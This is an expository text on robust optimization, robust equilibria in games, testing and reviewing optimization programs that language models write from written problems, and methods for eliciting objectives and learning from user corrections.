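Kurtz and van Parys describe conservatism as an obstacle to using robust optimization wherever extreme caution isn't warranted. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) gives power systems as an example, since too large an uncertainty set can lead to unnecessary construction that customers pay for. It adds that researchers have focused more on making sets large enough than on the harm of making them too large. It proposes learning the set's shape from data, based on the decision the set will inform. This helps with repeated forecasts but not with a weight that someone states once.

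Ben-Tal and Nemirovski reply that some limits are hard. A chemical plant, for example, can't use more of an ingredient than the previous stage produced. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski add that engineers already make the parts of a bridge 30 to 50 percent thicker than calculated. These arguments are strong for bridges but weak for soft limits, such as a budget that a director would happily extend. For soft limits, a penalty for exceeding the limit is more suitable than a guarantee of staying within it.

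Sometimes a plan is too cautious because the formulation fixes every decision in advance. In an example by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, x₁ and x₂ must add up to 1 and satisfy a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1. The uncertain numbers a₁ and a₂ add up to 2, and each is between 0.5 and 1.5. No single plan works for all such values, so the robust counterpart has no solution. But a planner who learns the values before deciding can choose (1, 0) if a₁ is at least 1 and (0, 1) otherwise. *Adjustable* robust optimization allows for this by making later decisions depend on what people will know by then. It usually restricts those decisions to linear rules to keep the computation manageable, but linear rules fail in this example because the solution jumps from one plan to the other.

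Another way to make a plan less cautious is to use what experienced people believe about the best achievable result. In *The Value of Human Expertise*, Sturt (2026) considers a company whose local store has earned $21 per customer with its best past selection of products. If the company trusts the store's manager, it may doubt that any selection could earn much more. It can then remove from the uncertainty set all the inputs under which some selection would earn much more than $21.

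The same method works for the town with four bus plans. Suppose the planners believe that no plan on the list is worth more than 66 to residents. The evening weight must then be between 45 and 55 percent, since otherwise the Evening or Morning plan would be worth more than 66. In this range, Mixed is worth at least 58, while the best guarantee without this belief is Even's 50.

When finding a plan's worst case is a convex problem, as it is here, Sturt proves that the most such a belief can add to the guarantee is the gap between the best guarantee for a planner who chooses before the inputs are known and the worst result for one who chooses afterwards. For the town, these values are 50 and 60, so the belief can raise the guarantee by at most 10. Because the belief may be wrong, Sturt recommends showing people each plan's guarantee for every possible ceiling on the best value. The town would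 see that Mixed guarantees 58 if the planners are right but only 44 if they aren't, while Even guarantees 50 either way.

Kurtz and van Parys address cases where nobody knows how large the errors could be, which is common when a machine-learning model supplies the numbers. For each possible error size, they compare a plan's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost achievable if that size were known. They then look for a plan that keeps this gap small for every size. In their experiments, this gave a better balance between average and worst-case results.

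### Games with uncertain payoffs

*Robust Game Theory* (Aghassi and Bertsimas, 2006) extended the worst-case rule to games. In a *robust-optimization equilibrium*, each player's strategy maximizes that player's worst-case expected payoff over the uncertainty set, given the other players' strategies. All players know the set and know that the others reason this way.

Crespi, Radi and Rocca proved in *Robust games* (2017) that, for a fairly general class of games, every such equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the nominal game for a suitable ε. If every payoff in the set is within ε of the supplied one, the worst-case payoff of any strategy is within ε of its supplied payoff. By the argument used for ordinary equilibria, the equilibrium is then a 2ε-equilibrium of the nominal game.

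In the inspection game, suppose the firm's loss from detected cheating is between 3 and 5 instead of exactly 4. A firm that follows the worst-case rule acts as if the loss were 5, so an audit rate of 16.7 percent makes it indifferent between cheating and complying. But if the loss is really 4 and the firm is less cautious, it gains an average of 0.17 by cheating at that audit rate, so it has a reason to cheat every time. The equilibrium protects players against errors in their own payoffs, provided the other players are cautious too. An inspector who is unsure about the firm's payoffs or its attitude to risk should use the methods for robust commitments instead.

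*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) develops equilibria based on minimax regret, an alternative to the worst-case rule.

### Errors outside the set

None of these guarantees applies to numbers outside the uncertainty set. A *globalized* robust counterpart allows violations there to grow only in proportion to the distance from the set, but it still covers only numbers that are already in the formulation.

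The manufacturer's formulation in the earlier example omits the rule that every machine needs a motor, x ≥ y. If the analyst protects the constraint 2x + 3y ≤ 10 against coefficients that are 5 percent too low, three machines and no motors use at most 9.45 of the 10 units, so the robust solution is the same as the nominal one. The manufacturer still can't carry it out, because no interval around the 2 or the 3 can add the missing constraint.

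## Checking that a model matches its written description

People now often use a language model to turn a written problem into a program for a solver. A faulty program may run without an error message, and the solver then returns an optimal plan for the wrong problem.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, gave 561 written problems to 11 language models, which produced 6,171 programs. The solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 of the programs, but 338 of those (7 percent) had the wrong optimal value. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 91 percent of the problems, and the weakest solved 37 percent. Accuracy was 94 percent on problems that split into independent parts, but only 27 percent on five problems designed for a technique that adds variables during the calculation. Newer language models are now available, so current error rates are probably lower.

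The true number of faulty programs is probably higher than 338, because a faulty program can return the right value by luck. For example, a program that omits a storage limit gives the right answer on any day when the limit doesn't matter. Experts labelled 6,292 outputs for *OptArgus* and found faults even in some with the right optimal value, including 31.1 percent of such outputs from one language model.

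Asking a language model to check its own work helps mainly when the program crashes. In a test described in *SemOPT*, three rounds of self-review fixed 66.7 percent of the programs that crashed or had no feasible solution. They fixed only 21.4 percent of the programs that ran but misrepresented the problem, which were also more common. Unlike a crash, a misunderstood constraint produces no error message for the model to work from.

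### Tests that every correct model must pass

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) develops tests that don't require knowing the right answer. The tests use the theory behind sensitivity ranges and shadow prices to work out how any correct formulation must respond when a number changes. First, someone lists the numbers in the description and gives each a role, such as capacity, requirement, cost, or the amount of a resource that an activity uses. The tests then change the numbers, solve the model again and compare the results.

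One example is a bakery chain that has to decide which of three depots to operate. Four stores need 90, 110, 70 and 100 crates a week. A depot can deliver only if it is operating.

| Depot | Weekly fee | Capacity in crates | Delivery cost per crate to stores 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aston | $840 | 260 | $4, $6, $9, $5 |
| Brook | $610 | 190 | $7, $3, $4, $8 |
| Carle | $700 | 220 | $6, $5, $7, $3 |

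The cheapest plan operates Brook and Carle and costs $2,760. A program for this problem has to pass the following tests.

1. Raise a capacity. Every plan that was possible before is still possible, so the minimum cost can't rise.
2. Raise a requirement. This can only rule plans out, so the minimum cost can't fall.
3. Set all the requirements to zero. The chain can then close every depot, so the minimum cost must be zero.
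4. Raise one cost so far that no sensible plan would pay it. The result must be the same as if that option didn't exist. With a fee of a million dollars for Brook, the cheapest plan uses Aston and Carle and costs $3,300, the same as if Brook were banned. A program that left out the fee would still use Brook, at a total of $2,150.
5. Exchange all the numbers for two depots. Only the names have changed places, so the minimum cost must stay the same.
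6. Ask for something impossible. The three depots can hold 670 crates in total, so if one store needs 1,000, the program must find no feasible plan.

Li and Hai run the last test only when they have a correct formulation to confirm that the changed problem is impossible, but a person can often see that it is impossible without one. They also test for diminishing returns. If the problem allows fractional values, each additional unit of a capacity must be worth no more than the one before.

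The exchange test can find errors that the other tests miss. Suppose the program divides Brook's fee by ten. Raising the fee still never lowers the cost, and a large enough fee still rules Brook out, so every test that changes only this fee passes. But exchanging Aston's and Brook's numbers changes the minimum cost from $2,211 to $2,164, because the program then divides Aston's fee by ten instead of Brook's.

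A failed test proves that something is wrong, because every correct formulation passes. It can also show where the error is. When Li and Hai swapped Brook's capacity with the second store's requirement, the minimum cost rose to $3,780, which looks plausible by itself. But the tests on the two swapped numbers failed: raising the "capacity" left no feasible plan, and raising the "requirement" made the plan cheaper.

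Passing these tests doesn't prove that a formulation is correct, because many wrong formulations also respond in sensible ways. The faulty staff-hours formulation that gave each of the agency's programs its own 100 hours passes all the tests. Adding staff-hours increases the total benefit, raising the cost per hour never does, and swapping the two programs' numbers leaves the total unchanged. Yet adding up the hours in the plan shows that the agency doesn't have enough staff to carry it out.

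The bakery program has a similar weakness. When Li and Hai deleted the rule that Brook must be operating before it can deliver, the minimum cost fell to $2,150 and every test still passed. The tests change only numbers that have a role in the description, and this rule has no number of its own. A person reading the plan would notice the mistake, because Brook delivers 180 crates while it is closed.

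### How many errors the tests find

Li and Hai started with 326 correct formulations of word problems and made 6,947 copies, each with one error. The tests flagged none of the correct formulations. They detected 56.1 percent of the errors of five core kinds, listed in the first five rows of this table.

| Error | Found with a correct formulation for reference | Found without one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing instead of maximizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
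| Upper limit entered as a lower limit, or the reverse | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Part of the objective left out | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| Two limits exchanged | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Resource use assigned to the wrong activity | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0% | 0% |

Someone checking a new program has no correct formulation to compare it with, so the last column is more realistic. Recalculated from these figures, the share of core errors found drops from 56.1 to about 29 percent. Omitted constraints are the biggest gap, but a simple check can reveal some of them. If the description gives a storage limit of 500 and the program never uses the number 500, the limit is probably missing. Li and Hai's system rejects such programs before it runs any tests.

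No test of this kind can find the errors in the last two rows. Doubling the whole objective is harmless, because the best plan stays the same. An extra constraint that has no effect in any of the tested cases could still rule out a good plan when the data change.

The tests also found 40.4 percent of the 1,321 errors that left the optimal value unchanged. Comparing the program's result with a known right answer would have missed all of these errors, which made up almost a quarter of those in the eight groups that the tests are designed to find.

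An earlier system, ReLoop, uses a simpler test. It reduces a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the capacity constraint as possibly missing if the result changes by less than 5 percent. Li and Hai applied this test to the same 326 correct formulations, and it flagged 54.9 percent of them. In the bakery example, it would wrongly flag Aston's capacity constraint, because Aston is closed in the best plan and its capacity has no effect on the cost. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Li and Hai prove that no threshold above zero eliminates them, and that with a threshold of zero the test never flags anything.

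Their own tests avoid false alarms only if the roles are right. In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned the roles and wrote the programs. For one set of problems, 562 programs returned the right value, and the tests flagged 155 of them. Li and Hai had a language model review all 155, then had people check the serious and doubtful cases and a sample of the rest. They concluded that 119 of the programs matched their descriptions and had been flagged because the roles were wrong. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had sometimes labelled an amount needed per unit as a total requirement. The other 36 were faulty, despite returning the right value.

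Li and Hai then skipped any test whose assumed role didn't match how the program used the number. This cut the 155 flags to 13, but the tests then found 15.9 percent of the wrong programs, down from 27.6 percent. Someone checking a single program can do better by reviewing the roles by hand. The bakery description has only 22 numbers, and deciding whether each one is a cost, a capacity or a requirement takes no mathematical training.

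### Review by other language models

A language model that reads both the description and the program can notice a missing rule even if the rule has no number. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two such reviews. In the first, one language model translates the formulation back into words, and another compares the result with an outline of the original problem. In the second, one language model describes the computed plan in words, and another looks for anything absurd. In one example, the review flagged a closed warehouse that was sending 90 units to a customer, the same kind of mistake as with the closed depot at Brook.

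The second review was better at finding most kinds of errors, but both were less reliable on constraints. The second review found 95 percent of the errors in variables, 94 percent of those in objectives, and 79 percent of those in constraints, while the comparison of outlines found 67 percent of the constraint errors. When the reviewers objected to a constraint, they were right 75 to 80 percent of the time.

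Liu and colleagues also report that, in a separate test on industrial problems, 83 to 93 percent of the reviewers' objections were correct. But 270 of the 300 formulations in that test were wrong, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right 90 percent of the time. In practice most formulations may be correct, so the number of false alarms on correct ones matters more.

*OptArgus* sends each program to language-model reviewers that specialize in the objective, the variables, the constraints or the code, then combines their findings into a short report. The specialists raised no false alarms on 85.3 percent of 484 correct programs, compared with 48.3 percent for a single reviewer based on the same language model. On 1,266 programs with one deliberate error each, the first finding identified the right part of the program 76.7 percent of the time and the exact error 40.3 percent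 of the time. Such a finding can therefore show a person where to start looking, but it is not reliable enough to serve as a diagnosis.

Li and Hai compared several methods on 132 faulty formulations and 60 correct ones.

| Method | Faulty formulations flagged | Correct formulations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's tests | 47.7% | 0% |
| Threshold test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Review by Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
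| Review by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| Majority of five reviews by DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The zero in the first row was guaranteed because Li and Hai chose the 60 correct formulations from those that had passed their tests. The faulty formulations include 24 with a doubled objective or a redundant constraint, which the tests can't detect. Of the other 108, the tests and the majority of five reviews together found 106. The reviews found 43 of these that the tests missed, and the tests found one that the reviews missed.

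The tests therefore added almost nothing to the number of errors found. Their advantage is that a failed test comes with a demonstration anyone can repeat, whereas somebody has to investigate a reviewer's objection to find out whether it is right. Most of the reviewer's wrong objections were that a formulation allowed fractional quantities. The reference formulations allowed them too, but a company that can only send out whole vans might consider the objection fair.

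### Checking simplified cases

A reviewer has to understand a whole formulation at once, which is difficult even for a specialist. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by using the solver to produce small, concrete questions. For each constraint in a program, the solver finds one plan that is safely within the limit, one exactly on it and one just beyond it. A language model then reads the original description and decides whether each plan is allowed. If it allows a plan that the program rules out, or the reverse, the program is probably wrong.

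One of their examples is a timber company with a storage capacity of 200,000. A faulty program divided this number by 10,000, which capped the inventory at 20. A language model could easily miss the mistake in the code, but when asked whether the company could store 21 units, it could correctly answer yes from the description.

The method tests the objective in a similar way. The solver fills in every value in the plan except one, such as the total profit, and the language model calculates the missing value from the description. In the timber program, this exposed a loop that charged the storage cost several times for the same stock.

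Abdul Rahman and colleagues generated up to ten programs for each problem and chose the one that passed the most checks. With GPT-4o, the chosen program was right 65.5 percent of the time, averaged over four sets of problems. When a program passed every check, it was right 91.5 percent of the time. With DeepSeek's R1, the corresponding figures were 72.8 and 78.5 percent. Passing every check is therefore useful evidence that a program is correct, though stronger evidence for GPT-4o than for R1. However, only 34 percent of GPT-4o's correct programs and 23 percent of R1's passed every check.

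Some wrong programs passed because the checker misread the description in the same way as the program's author. In one case, the problem was to maximize the profit of a company that made two dog foods, Meaties and Yummies. The program subtracted the cost of mixing and packaging but left out the cost of the grain and meat. On one attempt, the checker included the cost of these ingredients when it calculated the total profit, and the check correctly failed. On another attempt, it left them out too, so its answer matched the program's and the check passed.

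The program's plan was to make 50,000 packs of Meaties and 100,000 of Yummies. The reported profit of $307,500 includes only selling prices and processing costs, so it is too high by the entire cost of 400,000 pounds of grain and 300,000 pounds of meat. The plan is still optimal if the true profit on a pack of Meaties is between two-thirds of the profit on a pack of Yummies and twice that profit. Even then, the company could badly misjudge whether it can pay its bills.

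The same language model wrote and checked these programs, which makes a shared misreading more likely. A different language model, or a person who hasn't seen the program, may interpret the description differently. People can also answer the small questions generated with the solver. For example, a warehouse manager who can't read a formulation can still say whether 21 units would fit. But the questions come from the program, so they may not cover parts of the description that the program omits. Someone still has to match each sentence of the description to the part of the program that implements it. Finding requirements that are missing from the description itself takes a separate check against the real decision.

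### Games written by language models

To write down a game correctly, a language model has to get right the order of moves and what each player knows when choosing. Game theorists record both in a *game tree*, which branches at every choice and has payoffs at the ends. Points in the tree that a player can't tell apart form an *information set*, and the player has to choose the same way at all of them.

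Leaving out an information set can change the answer even when every payoff is right. In the inspection game, the inspector audits 20 percent of the time because the firm has to choose without knowing whether an audit is coming. If a program lets the firm see the inspector's decision first, the firm complies when there is an audit and cheats when there isn't. The inspector then loses 1 by auditing and 4 by not auditing, so the computed solution is to audit every time.

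Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, found that language models had particular trouble with hidden information. Their system therefore starts by having a language model read the description, explain what each player can't see and list the information sets. The model then uses this list to write code that builds the whole game tree in Gambit, a standard program for analysing games. If the code fails, the system returns the error message to the model for correction. Once the code works, Gambit can compute the equilibria.

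Deng and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 18 games whose descriptions they wrote themselves, including tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker. The best language model produced a correct game tree for all 18. The system also got every game right in a collection by Mensfelt and colleagues, which contains mostly two-player games with simultaneous moves and describes the same games in many ways.

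These tests measured whether a language model could reproduce a game that had a known correct form. They don't show whether it can estimate payoffs that nobody has written down, such as how much a firm fears losing its reputation. The error messages don't reveal wrong payoffs, because Gambit will accept a tree that gives the firm a gain of 4 for being caught instead of a loss of 4.

Some systems have the language model supply more of the game. Deng and colleagues describe work by Daskalakis and colleagues that turns a story into a game. A language model adds choices that the characters could have made but didn't, and Gambit computes an equilibrium to predict their behaviour. The story doesn't include what would have followed from those choices, so there is no correct version to compare the additions with.

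In a pipeline by Pehlke and Jansen, a language model assigns the payoffs and an exact solver then computes the solution. The solver's exactness is no evidence that the payoffs are right, so an analyst should treat the payoffs as one person's rough estimates and test the equilibrium over an interval of values for each one.

Tests like Li and Hai's can also expose some errors in a game. In the inspection game, doubling the firm's loss from detected cheating from 4 to 8 should reduce the equilibrium audit rate from 20 to 11 percent. If a program has entered the loss as a gain, the firm always cheats and the inspector always audits, even after the number is doubled. Deng and colleagues note that Mensfelt and colleagues have also proposed an automatic check that every correct game must pass.

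### Stated and implemented payoffs

A mismatch between a description and a program can also get into published results. In a 2026 audit paper, since corrected, the payoffs in the text differed from those in the program. The paper had reported a bluffing rate of 0.340, but the exact solution was 2/3.

A simple betting game shows how a single wrong payoff can have an effect of this size. Suppose there is 1 unit in the pot, and player 1 has an equal chance of getting a strong hand or a weak one. Player 1 can bet an amount b or give up the pot. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose the pot, or call and win or lose depending on the hand. Player 1 always bets with a strong hand. With a weak hand, player 1 has to bluff just often enough to make player 2 indifferent between folding and calling, which happens at a rate of

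b/(1 + b).

The rate is 2/3 with a bet of 2 and 1/3 with a bet of 0.5. If the description gives a bet of 2 but the program uses 0.5, the solver returns 1/3, which is correct for the program's game but wrong for the one described.

Checking a reported equilibrium is much easier than computing one. Suppose player 1 bluffs a third of the time with a bet of 2, so that one bet in four is a bluff. If player 2 calls, they gain 3 a quarter of the time and lose 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.75, so player 2 should always fold. But if player 2 always folds, player 1 should bluff every time, so a bluffing rate of 1/3 can't be part of an equilibrium of the game described.

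An analyst can check any small game by taking the reported strategies and calculating, from the payoffs in the written description, what each player could gain by switching. The check should not use the program's payoffs, because strategies computed from wrong payoffs can still pass a check that uses those same payoffs. If any player could gain more than rounding would explain, the analyst should print the payoffs the program uses at every endpoint of the game tree and compare them with the description.

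## Checking that the description captures the real decision

Checking a program against its written description can't reveal a rule that is missing from both, such as the manufacturer's rule that each machine needs a motor. Somebody at the factory knows the rule, and the analyst has to get that person to mention it.

### How much people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney measured how many of their own objectives people forget in *Generating Objectives* (2008). MBA students who had already chosen a business school wrote down everything that mattered to them in that choice. They then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of those matched something they had written. A second group, of executive MBA students, did the same and ranked their ten most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they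 had thought of unaided. A third group was looking for summer internships and had a week to think before handing in a list.

| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

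Participants had forgotten objectives that were important to them. Among the executive students, 79 percent had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 35 percent had missed the one they ranked first. On a scale of 1 to 9, the internship seekers rated the importance of the objectives they had listed at 7.4 on average, and those they had forgotten at 6.8.

Ticking a box is easier than thinking of an objective, so some people may have ticked items just to look thorough. But participants left about half of each master list unticked, and the internship seekers rated a decoy objective, mentoring other employees, only 2.9 on average.

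A more serious doubt is how much the omissions matter. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. For example, the internship list included both improving one's résumé and becoming more attractive to employers. A model that includes one loses little by omitting the other, because the same internships tend to do well on both. Omitting an objective matters more when it conflicts with the listed ones, because an optimizer will sacrifice it, as in the theorem on omitted attributes.

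Experienced managers also leave out objectives. In the 1990s, Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software for about an hour each, asked about categories such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. The merged list had 39 objectives, and the executives agreed that it described what the company wanted. On average, each had named 14 of the 39, and only one had named more than half.

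### Prompting people for more

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. Each then received one of six requests to add to the list. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt.

| Request | Objectives added, on average |
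|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing, with no warning | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any, under four category headings | 3.56 |

Only asking people to check their lists helped little, since just 20 percent added anything. Most of the improvement came from the warning, and a high target helped further even though people fell well short of it. Across all six groups, the added objectives were about as important to people as the original ones.

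Category headings had a limited effect. The 3.56 in the last row is not reliably higher than the 2.77 for the warning alone. In another experiment, people who had headings from the start wrote longer lists but missed as many objectives on the master list as people who had no help. People who first saw four sample objectives missed more, possibly because the samples narrowed their thinking.

The number of added lines can also overstate the improvement. Doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic finished a first list, then saw headings and added 4.5 lines, but those lines covered only 2.9 more of the objectives the students considered relevant.

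These results support asking for objectives in a particular order. Each person first makes a list alone. The analyst then warns that the list is probably less than half complete, asks the person to double its length, and only afterward offers categories, such as short-term and long-term effects or the different groups affected. The analyst merges the lists last, because people who hear others' ideas early may stop looking for their own. The same order seems sensible for constraints, although the experiments covered only objectives.

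A long list of objectives can count the same thing twice, because people list means as well as ends. Asking why each objective matters can reveal the overlap. If "a good résumé" and "attractive to employers" both matter only because they lead to a job, the analyst should combine them before anyone assigns weights, since splitting a criterion can change its total weight.

### Using the computed plan to find gaps

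People who can't state a rule often notice when a plan breaks it, so an analyst can ask them to review the plan before anyone relies on it.

One way to check the description is to have the people responsible write down roughly what plan they expect before they see the computed one. Once they have seen it, they can too easily think of reasons why the computer must be right. The manufacturer's manager would presumably expect as many motors as machines, so a computed plan of three machines and no motors would lead the manager to question the model. A surprising plan doesn't prove that the model is wrong, though. A furniture manager who expected to make some chairs may accept a plan without them on learning that each chair loses 60 cents. If the manager is still not persuaded after seeing the numbers, the analyst should keep asking what the model lacks.

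Another way is to show people several plans that are almost equally good in the model but look very different. To find them, the analyst adds a constraint that the value must be at least, say, 90 percent of the best, then uses the solver to find the plan that differs most from those already found. For the manufacturer, the only other whole-number plan within 10 percent of the computed value of 15 is two motors and two machines, worth 14. A manager who sees the two plans side by side will choose the second and can probably explain why.

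The agency's plans (50, 50) and (0, 100) have nearly equal value in the model, so if the director strongly prefers one, the model probably omits or badly undervalues something. The director might say that closing the first program would break a promise to its clients. In that case, the formulation needs a minimum number of hours for that program. If the director doesn't mind which plan is used, there is no need to defend the exact split.

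Comparing plans can also expose constraints that shouldn't be there. Fellahi's software can remove a constraint, solve again and compare the result with the original plan. Without the budget limit, the agency would put all 100 hours into the first program, spending 200 units instead of 150 for an extra benefit of 0.5. Someone will probably object to that plan, but if nobody objects to a plan that a constraint had forbidden, the constraint may be out of date.

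To find out what would make the computed plan unacceptable, the analyst can also ask each person to imagine that the organization adopted the plan and abandoned it within a week, and to write down why. The analyst then checks whether the formulation accounts for each reason. For the furniture company, someone might write "we had already built the desks when the orders fell through". That answer would show the analyst that the model leaves out when the company learns the demand.

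### When a model is good enough

These exercises could produce details forever, most of which wouldn't change the decision. The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips proposed a stopping rule in *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), which calls a model *requisite* if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people who own the problem compare the model's results with their intuitions, and any unease leads them to develop the model further. When no new intuitions arise, they stop.

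*Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (Phillips, 2025) describes the case that led to the idea. A British manufacturer earned 70 percent of its revenue from its best-selling product, but the product had nearly killed a user, and the managing director feared a government ban. Over 11 months, the board repeatedly refused to change the design. When Phillips drew a tree of the possible decisions and events, the managing director remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added that risk.

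The directors still disagreed about probabilities and profits. According to *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), they made the assumptions more and more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead. That took three changes together, and no director believed all the resulting assumptions. The board approved the new design without agreeing on the numbers, because the directors could see from the model that their disagreements didn't affect the choice.

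A group that follows this rule may stop too early, since the experiments on objectives show that a group can run out of new intuitions simply because nobody has prompted it. The 1984 paper partly addresses this by recommending participants with varied views and some adversarial argument. It would be safer still to stop only after the warnings, the alternative plans and the question about failure have produced nothing that changes the decision.

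Agreement also doesn't make a decision right. All three pessimistic assumptions could have been true even though no director believed them all. Phillips's evidence comes from his own consulting and is mostly about whether clients felt able to act. One client, the head of a large computer company, tried out different assumptions about how to allocate £200 million and then said he knew what to do, but Phillips never found out what he decided.

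### Learning from corrections

Some gaps in a model appear only when people start using it and changing its plans. When the manufacturer's manager changes a plan for three machines and no motors to two of each, many repairs to the model would make the computer return the corrected plan. The table shows the plans that four of these repairs would produce for later orders, with the number of motors listed first and machines second. The original order allows 10 units of production capacity and 4 of handling capacity.

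| Repair | Original order (10 and 4) | Both limits doubled (20 and 8) | More production capacity only (12 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a motor for each machine | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Cut the value of a machine from 5 to 2.5 | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Allow at most two machines | (2, 2) | (6, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Require at least two motors | (2, 2) | (2, 5) | (2, 2) |

All four repairs fit the one correction, but only the true rule handles the other orders. The plans (0, 4) and (2, 5) include machines without motors. The plan (6, 2) is possible but worth 22, while (4, 4) is worth 28. Corrections to the two later orders would rule out the three wrong repairs, and so would asking the manager for a reason.

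*Inverse optimization* is the standard mathematical method for learning from such corrections. It takes decisions and finds an objective, constraints or both that would make those decisions optimal or nearly optimal (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, *Inverse Optimization*, 2021).

Suppose the agency estimated the benefit of an hour at 0.99 in the first program and 1.00 in the second, so the computer returned (0, 100), and the director changed the plan to (50, 50). If the constraints are right, the director's plan is optimal when an hour in the first program is worth between 1 and 2 times an hour in the second. Many pairs of benefits meet that condition, so the usual method picks the pair closest to the original estimates. Here it could raise 0.99 to 1.00 and leave the second benefit unchanged. But the two plans would then tie, and the solver might still return the rejected one, so the analyst should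 also require the rejected plan to be worse by some margin.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- Someone has already written down the right kind of model, with only some of its numbers unknown.
- The person who made the decision was optimizing that model. In the classical version, every observed decision must be exactly optimal. Newer versions allow for noise and inconsistency by making the decisions as close to optimal as possible.
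- The parts of the model that the method doesn't estimate are correct. *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018) notes that most research has estimated the objective and taken the constraints as given. Estimating both together is generally a nonconvex problem, which is much harder to solve reliably.

A correction sometimes shows that the second or third assumption is false. Suppose the director changes (50, 50) to (60, 30), which spends the whole budget but leaves 10 staff-hours unused. With the existing constraints, this plan is optimal only if an hour in the first program is worth exactly twice an hour in the second. That would be a coincidence, so a missing limit is more likely, such as room for only 30 hours in the second program this month. If the director chose (40, 40), which leaves both staff and money unused, the plan wouldn't be optimal for any positive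 benefits per hour, so either a rule is missing or the director made a mistake.

### Repairing the formulation automatically

TACIT, the repair system built by Bouscary and colleagues, combines a solver with a language model. The solver looks for a simple inequality that every corrected plan satisfies and some rejected plans break. The language model, which can use background knowledge such as the fact that machines contain motors, then turns the inequality into a sensible general rule. In one staffing problem, employees 3 and 5 could never work on the same day. The solver found this rule for a single day, and the language model extended it to every day.

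Some repairs need new variables, so adding an inequality on the existing ones isn't enough. For these, the language model proposes the form of a rule and the solver fits the numbers. In a problem where one facility could supply at most half of any customer's demand, the language model proposed a cap on the share of each customer's demand that each facility could supply. The solver set the caps at 0.5 for that facility and at 1 for the others, where they had no effect.

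Bouscary and colleagues tested TACIT on 38 faulty formulations, with 128 example cases for each. A repair counted as successful if its plans were feasible and within 1 percent of the best value in all 256 new cases. With the strongest language model, TACIT repaired 78.9 percent of the formulations. The best alternative, in which the same language model rewrote the program from the corrections, repaired 60.5 percent. These figures count a formulation as repaired if any of five runs succeeded. Averaged over the runs, the success rates were 64.2 percent for TACIT and 46.8 percent for the alternative, which is closer to what to expect from a single run.

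The users' corrections were simulated. The researchers wrote the correct formulation for each problem, hid it from TACIT, and used that formulation's optimal plans as the corrections, so the simulated users never contradicted themselves or made a mistake. In another test, with a weaker language model, the corrections were up to 5 percent worse than the best plan, and the average success rate fell from 45.3 to 40.5 percent. But even these corrections obeyed every true constraint and were better than the plans they replaced.

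Real users may be less reliable, and TACIT's design makes some of their mistakes dangerous. TACIT begins by deleting every constraint that any correction violates, and it rejects any repair that would rule out a correction. If one hurried user submitted a correction that overloaded a truck, TACIT would delete the weight limit and couldn't restore one low enough to forbid that load. Anyone using such a system should remove doubtful corrections before running it and review the deleted constraints by hand.

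### Deciding whether the model or the user is wrong

TACIT assumes that people change a plan only when they have a strictly better one. Research on people who work with algorithms suggests that this is often false, although most of that research is about predictions and prices, not complete plans.

Some computed answers are so absurd that anyone would be right to override them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two pricing failures in *Believing in Analytics*. In one, software offered a textbook for $23 million. The other priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

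In less obvious cases, whether an override improves the decision depends on who makes it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which only some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Adding information that the algorithm didn't use made the better judges' decisions easier to predict but the other judges' decisions harder to predict. This suggests that the better judges picked out the useful parts of the extra information. Having information that the model lacks is therefore not enough to justify an override.

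The review also cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who didn't, but still worse on average than the algorithm alone. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own knowledge was more valuable, and too little when that knowledge was less valuable.

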